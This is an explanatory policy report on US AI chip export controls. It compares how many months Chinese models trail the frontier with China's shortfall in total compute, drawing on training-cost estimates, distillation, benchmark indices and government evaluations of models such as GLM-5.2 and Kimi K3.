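# Frontier capability lag versus compute volume lag under AI chip export controls

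## What it means to be behind in capability or in total compute

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. These chips supply compute, the processing capacity that AI companies use to train models, run experiments and serve users. A country that cannot buy enough of them can fall behind in two ways. Its best model may trail the best model elsewhere, or it may build a good model but lack the chips to train many others, run large experiments or serve hundreds of millions of people. The two shortfalls can differ in size, so someone who measures only the first can miss the second.

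### What the controls restrict, and why

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the first rules on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, or equipment for making advanced chips, and the rules also covered some chips made outside the United States. The first thresholds still let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China the A800 and H800, which were slightly modified versions of existing products, according to Lennart Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025). The bureau revised the controls in two further rules in 2023 and updated the technical specifications in 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Chinese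 companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until 19 November 2026, when a new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), required licences for much of that business.

The stated aims have concerned hardware and its military uses more than the quality of any AI model. In 2022 the bureau said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan had named computing as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade. The United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan replaced that policy, saying of advanced logic and memory chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead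 as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). The bureau's announcement contains no target for how far Chinese AI models should trail, so anyone who judges the controls by that lag is using a standard the bureau did not set in 2022.

### Three uses of AI chips

AI companies use their chips mainly for three things. The first is the final training run, the single large computation that produces a released model. The second is experiments, which include running small trials, testing whether an idea still works at larger scale, generating synthetic training data, and training models that the company never releases. The third is inference, which means running a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks.

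Outsiders' figures for the cost of training a model usually cover only the final run, which is a small part of what a company spends on compute for research and development (R&D). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' R&D compute spending with what their final runs would have cost. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from documents the firms published before listing in Hong Kong. They then estimated the number of operations used to train each released model, divided by the speed chips reach in practice, and multiplied by a rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Final runs made up 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At the American company OpenAI, they made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion spent on R&D compute in 2024.

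These estimates have wide error bars. Excluding one family of video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. Still, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, a small fraction of what OpenAI spent, and both companies spent most of their research compute money on work other than final runs.

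Inference also uses a large share of compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving around a billion users and research and development, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, which also published Denain and Wu's estimates. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about a twentieth of the company's compute.

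This is why a benchmark score is such a partial measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score belongs to one model. It reflects the final run that produced the model and the experiments that taught the company how to set up that run. It also reflects only the most successful product of the two, because nobody ranks a company by its abandoned models. Inference hardly enters. A model that serves ten thousand people a day would get the same score if it served a billion. (Testers do use some inference compute, and a model often scores higher if it can spend more on each problem, but a test occupies a trivial share of a country's chips.)

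### Two ways of being behind

The capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a rival's best model reaching it. If an American model first reached some score on a test in January and the best Chinese model reached it in August, the lag at that score is seven months. The lag may well be different on another test.

The compute volume lag is the shortfall in a rival's total usable compute. Analysts can express it as the ratio of the leader's total to the rival's, or as the number of years since the leader had as much as the rival has now. To add up different kinds of chips, they need a common unit such as the B300-equivalent, the number of Nvidia B300s that would match a chip's processing throughput. How useful a chip is also depends on more than its specified throughput. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman,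 2025) notes that developers often call the software for Huawei's AI chips unstable and poorly documented, and that Nvidia's chips exchange data with one another much faster. A ratio based on specified throughput alone therefore probably understates the shortfall.

Heim, writing for RAND, compared AI compute to factory equipment to explain how the two lags can differ. A manufacturer with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes far fewer units and has little room to try out new products. Its costs per unit are also higher, because its machinery is older and it spreads its fixed costs over fewer sales. Similarly, Heim argued, a country with less compute can put enough of it into a few priority projects to train competitive models. But the shortage limits how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy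 them. Heim put the American advantage in total compute at roughly tenfold in spring 2025, but still expected Chinese models to match American ones that year. Heim thought this advantage mattered because an economy can employ AI systems as virtual workers only in proportion to the chips it has to run them.

A company with much less total compute can still match the leader's largest training run if that run uses a modest share of the leader's compute. A run that needs a twentieth of the leader's compute would need two-fifths of the compute of a rival with an eighth as much. Training had grown from two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025, and Heim wrote that if the trend continued, the controls might eventually have a stronger effect. On Denain and Wu's figures, working out how to build a frontier model also takes several times more compute than training it, so a company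 short of chips is constrained at the design stage as well, unless it can learn the design from someone else.

Others doubt, for roughly this reason, that the two lags can stay far apart. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. It considers faster innovation, copying, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and concludes, on what it calls pretty limited evidence, that together they probably cannot make up a tenfold shortage. Its guess about why Chinese models had not fallen far behind is that the compute gap had not grown much. If so, a growing compute ratio should eventually widen the capability lag, whereas on Heim's account the best Chinese model could catch up while the ratio stood at ten.

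### From a ratio to a number of years

The capability lag comes in months and the compute ratio does not, so setting them side by side takes a conversion. Suppose the leader's stock of compute multiplies by a factor *g* every year. Then *T* years ago the stock was smaller than it is today by a factor of *g* to the power *T*. If the leader now has *r* times as much as the rival, the leader had the rival's present amount at the moment when *g* to the power *T* equals *r*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

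years behind = ln(ratio) / ln(annual growth factor of the leader's stock)

Current estimates put the United States' compute stock at about 8.1 times China's. The natural logarithm of 8.1 is 2.09. If the US stock doubles every year, dividing by ln 2 (0.69) puts China 3.0 years behind. If it triples every year, dividing by ln 3 (1.10) puts China 1.9 years behind. These lags differ by more than a year, so the growth rate needs to be estimated carefully.

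Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (an older chip used, like the B300, as a unit of compute), with similar growth likely in 2026. A newer Epoch AI figure is lower, about 2.5 times a year since 2024, but it measures growth in the capacity added each quarter, not in the stock. If the stock tripled to 20 million, the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If it adds 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will end the year at about 53 million, or 2.7 times its size at the start. At that rate, a ratio of 8.1 corresponds to a lag of 2.1 years.

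| Annual growth | What grows at that rate | Years behind at a ratio of 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | illustration only | 3.0 |
| 2.5x | world's quarterly additions since 2024 | 2.3 |
| 2.7x | world stock in 2026, worked out from those additions | 2.1 |
| 3x | world stock in 2025 | 1.9 |
| 4x | OpenAI's own compute in 2024 and 2025 | 1.5 |

Except in the last row, the measured growth rates are for the whole world's stock, but the formula uses the American stock, which has probably grown a little faster. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. If the ratio of the American stock to the world's rises at the same rate, about 7% a year, the American growth factor is nearly 2.9 and the lag is 2.0 years, which is a fair working figure for late 2026.

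The formula assumes steady growth over the whole period. Growth has not been steady, but this makes little difference to the result here. Dividing 53 million by 8.1 gives 6.6 million, and the world's stock at the end of 2024 was about 6.7 million, so looking up the date directly also gives a lag of two years. Errors in the ratio have a limited effect because the lag depends on the ratio's logarithm. For example, the United States has roughly ten times China's compute in the text of Heim's commentary, but the accompanying chart shows 77% for the United States and 12% for China, a ratio of 6.4. With threefold annual growth, the two ratios give lags of 2.1 and 1.7 years.

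A rival whose compute stock is two years behind the leader's will not necessarily catch up in two years. The time it needs to reach the leader's present stock depends on its own growth. If the leader has 8.1 times as much compute and the rival's stock only doubles each year, the rival needs 3.0 years, and by then a leader that tripled its stock every year would have about 27 times what it has now. The lag in years also shrinks when the leader grows faster. At a fixed ratio of 8.1, the rival is 3.0 years behind a leader that doubles its stock each year and 1.9 years behind one that triples it, yet it can run the same number of copies of a model in either case. The ratio is therefore a better measure of how much work a country can do with AI at a given moment.

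A country's total compute also doesn't show how much its leading developers have. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute, all of them American, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other work, such as social media recommender systems. If a country is two years behind in total chips, its best laboratory could be less than two years behind if the country concentrates its chips, or more than two years behind if it spreads them over dozens of companies.

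The first question is whether the controls make Chinese models arrive later, leave China short of chips to use the models it has, or both, and how much of either gap would exist without the controls. The second is which lag matters for which purpose. A government might want AI to speed up AI research, strengthen its armed forces or deter a rival, and the same shortage may not hold it back in each case.

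## Theory: how a country with fewer chips can build a model near the frontier

### Matching a single training run

Suppose a leading country can do 100 units of computation in a year and uses 10 of them for the final training run of its best model, leaving 90 for experiments, other models and inference. A rival with 20 units can also use 10 for a final run, and if it sets up the run equally well, it gets an equally good model. It then has 10 units left. The leader has five times as much compute in total, but nine times as much for everything else.

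The ratio of remaining compute is always larger than the ratio of total compute, and it climbs quickly as the run takes up more of the rival's compute. If each country spends 15 units on the run, the leader has 85 left and the rival has 5, a ratio of 17. If each spends 19, the ratio is 81. The two countries would be level on a benchmark in each case.

Now let the leader's run grow to 30 units. The rival has only 20, so it can't match the run even if it stops doing everything else. In practice it falls behind sooner, because it needs some compute for experiments and for its users. Four quantities decide when:

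- *r*, the ratio of the leader's total compute to the rival's
- *f*, the share of the leader's compute that goes into the final run
- *s*, the largest share of its own compute that the rival can put into one run
- *e*, the rival's saving: how many times less compute it needs than the leader did to get the same result

The volume gap turns into a capability gap when

r × f > s × e

With a run of 10 units, the left side is 5 × 0.1, or 0.5, so a rival that can spare half its compute just keeps up. With a run of 30 units, the left side is 1.5, so that rival keeps up only if it can get the same result with a third of the leader's computation.

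The relevant compute ratio is often between two laboratories, and it can be much smaller than the ratio between their countries. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought puts the American advantage in total compute at about nine to one, but a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one. If final training runs take a twentieth of the American laboratory's compute, as OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 suggest, the Chinese laboratory could match those runs with about 18% of its own compute.

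A rival can also use half as many chips for twice as long. But its model then arrives later, and a training run can only usefully last so long, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods and overtake one that is still training. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects the leaders' own runs to reach it around 2027. Once they do, a rival can't make up for having fewer chips by training for longer than the leader.

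A rival that can't match the leader's run today will be able to match it later, because better algorithms reduce the compute that training needs. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, 2025) says they have halved the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The rival that can use 10 units of compute when the leader's run took 30 has to make up a factor of three. If its compute doubles every year, its effective compute grows by a factor of 5.7 a year, and it matches the leader's run in ln 3 / ln 5.7 = 0.63 years, or about eight months. If its compute doesn't grow at all, it needs 13 months. So even after the condition fails, a fivefold gap in total compute can produce a capability lag of less than a year.

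### Falling costs help the leader too

Cheaper training does not necessarily close the gap, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, hardware determines how much computation a developer gets per dollar, and algorithms determine how much performance the developer gets from that computation. Both improve over time. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

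Rising efficiency has two effects. Through what they call the access effect, a given level of performance needs less investment each year, so more developers can reach it. Through the performance effect, a given investment buys more performance each year, which benefits the biggest investor as much as anyone. In their example, efficiency improves until a large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. After further improvement, a mid-sized company can train one too, and eventually so can an individual. But by the time the mid-sized company does so, the large investor has a better model. A follower that reaches last year's frontier therefore shows that costs fell, but the leader may be as far ahead as before.

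Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, and some of the changes help the follower. If performance on a task has a ceiling, the leader gains little from further efficiency while the follower keeps improving. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more computing power now helps little. Benchmarks also have ceilings, so a test on which both countries' models score near the maximum will show a smaller gap than a harder test.

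Other changes help the leader. Large companies have raised their spending much faster than small ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Large companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4. If followers don't get the new methods, their costs fall more slowly than the leader's.

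Under export controls, a Chinese company that can't buy newer chips misses improvements in hardware but still benefits from any improvement in algorithms that it can learn about or discover. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected that by 2027 a developer confined to older, permitted chips would pay roughly ten times as much to train a given model, if the controls were maximally effective and their technical threshold didn't change. Even so, he projected that this developer would reach frontier capabilities only two to three years after the leading developers did.

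The two numbers are consistent. Scharre assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, so offsetting a tenfold penalty, which requires 3.3 doublings, would take 27 to 30 months. The estimate depends on the improvements staying widely available, and Scharre warned that capabilities would spread more slowly if laboratories kept their methods to themselves.

### Copied methods and distillation

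A follower can raise *e*, the saving in the condition above, by learning from the leader. One way is to copy the leader's methods, which spread through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, with perhaps half the training compute. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

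The follower skips the leader's failed experiments, which saves a lot of compute if experiments use several times as much as the final run. But it doesn't skip all of them. If it did, followers would probably use a larger share of their research compute for final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their three companies. MiniMax fits it, since its share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion. Copying also takes time. If a new run lasts three months, a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still be three months late.

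Copying may not help the follower more than the leader, because American companies read DeepSeek's papers too. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* accepts that algorithmic secrets leak, which makes a large gap in methods hard to sustain. But it argues that talent can't fully replace chips, because researchers need compute to find new methods.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model (the teacher), collects the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar text. In the original technique, the student learned from all the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible next words, but an outsider who pays for access usually sees only the finished text. The teacher's developer has already done the long trial and error that made good answers likely. The student starts with examples of those answers,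 so it needs far less trial and error.

Distillation can require little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The examples averaged some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or 4 billion in total, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many, in the main phase of training its V3 model. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, scored 72.6%, while the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

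The overall compute savings from distillation are uncertain. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the compute needed severalfold on one science test and more than a hundredfold on one mathematics test. The wide spread suggests that narrow tests overstate the abilities of distilled models. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but less than tenfold. Even a threefold saving would let the rival in the example match the 30-unit run with 10 units of its own.

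The follower would still have only 10 units for everything else, while the leader would have 70. Distillation doesn't give the follower chips to serve users or experience in finding new methods. It also works poorly if the student is much smaller than the teacher, so the follower still has to train a large base model. For strong reasoning, the follower probably also has to run reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. A student trained only on a teacher's answers has no obvious way to surpass the teacher. The teacher's owner can also withhold its best models or block suspicious customers, as American companies increasingly did in 2026.

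However, the dependence on access makes a lead in models fragile in one respect. Parrack points out that a rival could close much of the American lead overnight by distilling American models, stealing their parameters or copying the secrets behind them. A rival has no similar shortcut for closing a ninefold lead in chips.

### What DeepSeek V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. These models became the standard evidence that a company short of chips could keep up, largely because of V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million.

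DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had adapted to the first export rules. The main phase took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

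DeepSeek's figures are plausible, though some people doubted them. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, so 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the 14.8 trillion tokens. To do this in the reported hours, each chip had to average about 35% of its specified speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to reach a similar estimate of about 2.5 million chip-hours. It concludes that V3 follows the usual relationships between model size, data and compute.

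The omissions from the $5.6 million figure matter more than its accuracy. According to DeepSeek's report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If the final run used the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the full amount was between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek also used an earlier model in the R1 series to teach V3 some of its reasoning, and its table of costs has no entry for training that earlier model. DeepSeek had also owned more chips than the 2,048 in the cluster. Lin and Heim at RAND note that it bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, before the controls began, and suggest that these may have helped it develop its efficient methods.

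The $5.6 million is V3's cost, though people often attribute it to R1 as well. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes R1 as the same size as V3, with a large amount of reinforcement learning added. R1 reasoned roughly as well as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations in total, most of which probably went into training V3. Epoch's figure for o1 is ten times higher, but Epoch calls it a speculative guess. Even if the guess is right, DeepSeek built R1 after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

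The case supports the allocation argument quite well, because a company with a modest cluster matched a particular run. It is weaker evidence that the controls had failed, because Lin and Heim consider the H800 equal in performance to the H100, which the rules were meant to block. The H800 had 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20, which Nvidia could still sell in China after the October 2023 revision. At the same utilisation, V3's 57 days on 2,048 chips would have become more than a year on the same number of H20s, far too long for a run to be worth doing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's own chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

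Some commentators concluded instead that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient and that the controls had backfired. Lin and Heim replied that American companies could apply the same methods to far more chips, which is the performance effect. Their reply is right about the leader's advantage, but it doesn't settle whether DeepSeek would have looked as hard for efficiency gains with plenty of chips.

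### Does China need parity or a critical mass?

If capability depends on one good training run, a country needs enough chips in one place for that run, but it doesn't need as many in total as its rival. Barath Harithas makes this argument in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but argued that these totals were not decisive because China could pool its chips. At least one Chinese laboratory could then match the largest American runs, which used about 100,000 chips at the time, and could possibly keep pace as they grew to 300,000–500,000 or more.

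By count, 4.6 million chips are enough for this. A cluster of 100,000 would use 2% of them, and one of 500,000 would use 11%. A laboratory that finishes its final run in three months can use the same chips for research during the other nine, so the run takes a quarter of its annual compute, close to MiniMax's share.

China's chips are not alike. Of the total, CSIS counts 1.9 million as H20s and a similar export model. If all of them were H20s, they would have about the computing performance of 280,000 H100s. Another 1.9 million are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. Heim, writing for RAND, estimated that China might need 300,000 of the better model, the 910C, to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, with more energy and harder engineering. At that rate, matching 500,000 B200s would take 1.5 million 910Cs, a number equal to most of the Ascends in the CSIS count. To gather that many, someone would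 have to make Chinese companies give up chips that they use for their own models and customers.

So the critical-mass argument holds for training runs of the size usual in 2025 but weakens as runs grow. Harithas agrees that larger runs weaken it. If the trends CSIS cites continue, a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030, and a patchwork of smuggled, modified and domestic chips would no longer be enough.

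### The forecast that controls bite harder as runs grow

Scharre, Harithas and Heim all expected something like this. Whether it happens depends on how fast the largest training runs grow compared with the rival's supply of chips. In 2024 Scharre put the doubling time for the compute used in the largest runs at seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. Suppose this growth continues from the starting point of the first example, while the leader's total compute triples each year and the rival's doubles.

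| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's total | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Final run | 10 | 33 | 108 |
| Rival's total | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Run as a share of the leader's total | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Run as a share of the rival's total | 50% | 82% | 135% |

The change has little effect on the leader, but in the second year the training run needs more compute than the rival has in total. If the rival's compute also grew 3.3 times a year, the run would still use 50% of it, and compute would not become a constraint. The forecast therefore depends as much on China's access to chips as on the size of models.

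In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead and had about seven times China's compute. That capability gap is well short of the two to three years Scharre projected for 2027, but it isn't the parity Heim expected for 2025 either. Critics in Lawfare argue that the gap even narrowed during three years of tightening controls.

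This counts against anyone who expected quick results, but it doesn't test Scharre's projection, which assumed that controls worked perfectly and that the rival could neither obtain restricted chips nor rent them abroad. The real controls did not prevent either. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Chinese companies could also rent such chips abroad until 19 November 2026.

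The first signs of a stronger effect date from the week after that change. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes unnamed people who say that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, normally leaves about six months between major releases and expects 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but the new limits could delay it to early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like one three or four times as large, which is the kind of saving a developer would look for when it lacks the compute for a larger training run.

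Even doubling the interval between releases would add only three months to Moonshot's average lag, if each new model comes out the same number of months behind the frontier as the last and the frontier moves steadily. Just before a new release, Moonshot's best model would be six months further behind than it is at that point in the current cycle. China's best model would slip by less than Moonshot's if other Chinese companies released models in between, and by more if they had all lost the same chips.

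## Model tests: how many months Chinese models trail

Judging whether the November 2026 rule sets Chinese developers back requires knowing how far behind they were before it. Estimates of their lag in 2026 range from just over one month to about eight. Much of this range comes from the choice of test, because the same Chinese model can be near the American frontier at office work but more than half a year behind in mathematics.

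### Indices that combine many tests

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*, and each model gets a capability *c*. In the usual form of the method, a statistical fit chooses all these numbers together so that

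expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

comes as close as possible to the scores the models actually got. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steep slope means that the benchmark separates models of similar ability well. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and the scale has no ceiling. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

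By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o3 146.8 in April, so Qwen3-Max was five to six months behind. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, also between the two American models, but it came out in December, so it was about eight months behind. The scores are uncertain. The interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a range equal to almost a year of progress at the frontier.

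Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a simpler index, a weighted average of test results on a scale from 0 to 100. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions count equally in the current version, 5.0.1. The nine tests include simulated office projects that last several weeks, changes to open-source software, and 3,000 factual questions on which made-up answers lower the score. scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. Artificial Analysis picks the weights by hand, and in July 2026 short coding problems and tests of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) made up 58% of the total.

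### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs open-weight Chinese models on its own servers and compares them with American ones. It too uses item response theory, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the new DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

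The results on single tests, in percent, vary much more than these summaries suggest:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
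| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, so developers can't have trained their models on its answers. This suggests that Z.ai tuned GLM-5.2 to public tests to some extent. But ExploitBench is public and also shows a wide gap, while the near ties are on tests where every strong model now scores close to the maximum. The difficulty of the tests probably explains as much of the pattern as their secrecy does. On the school mathematics test, for example, GLM-5.2 made nearly three times as many mistakes as Mythos Preview, but there are only 30 problems and the difference is within the margin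 of error, so the test can't distinguish a lag of one month from a lag of one year.

Outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls. But CAISI took some care to treat the Chinese model fairly. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, including a prompt that raised the mathematics scores by 5–10%, and reproduced the company's own results on two benchmarks.

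### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, using the method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses over a hundred tasks, mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and finds the task length at which the success rate is 50%. This length is the model's time horizon, which was about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

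METR found that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable at autonomous tasks as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of six months or a little more. The newest Chinese model METR had added by May 2026 was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, so these results are too old to establish the lag in late 2026. If time horizons double about every four months, as scaling01 says, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader can.

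A forum writer, louismegatron, argued in April 2026 that Chinese open-weight models could match American ones on METR's tasks if users ran them twice, and would still be cheaper. A second attempt would raise a 50% success rate to 75% if attempts were independent, but in METR's data they aren't. Of the tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded on half its attempts at the mixed tasks, a second try would raise the overall rate only from 50% to 58%. The user would also have to recognise the successful attempt. Running everything twice also takes twice the chips, and China is short of chips.

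### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Moonshot described it as competitive with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

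Independent tests partly supported this. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points and third place, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the latter released by Anthropic only seven weeks earlier. K3 came first on a test of automating office software and second on the simulated office projects. It did clearly worse than its predecessor only on factual questions, where its hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39%. Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time.

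K3 did much worse on other tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. British and American government testers reported a similar weakness at hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest released American models completed it in six and seven.

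scaling01 used the first available results to estimate K3's ECI at 155.5, which is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro and corresponds to a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same method applied to the Artificial Analysis index gives 1.2 to 1.6 months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that the ECI estimate was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and thought that K3's practical performance was about what one would expect from a Kimi model of its size. On that reading, Moonshot didn't break the trend. It trained a much bigger model, which it can't easily do again soon, and it had some help from distilling Claude.

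K3 soon fell further behind the leader. By 6 August Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 points, according to Artificial Analysis. In October Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came fourth with 55 points, three behind the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) in the Korean newspaper ETNews. K3.1 Pro scored lower than the older K3, but the leader's score had also dropped, from 63 to 58, which means that Artificial Analysis had moved to harder tests in between.

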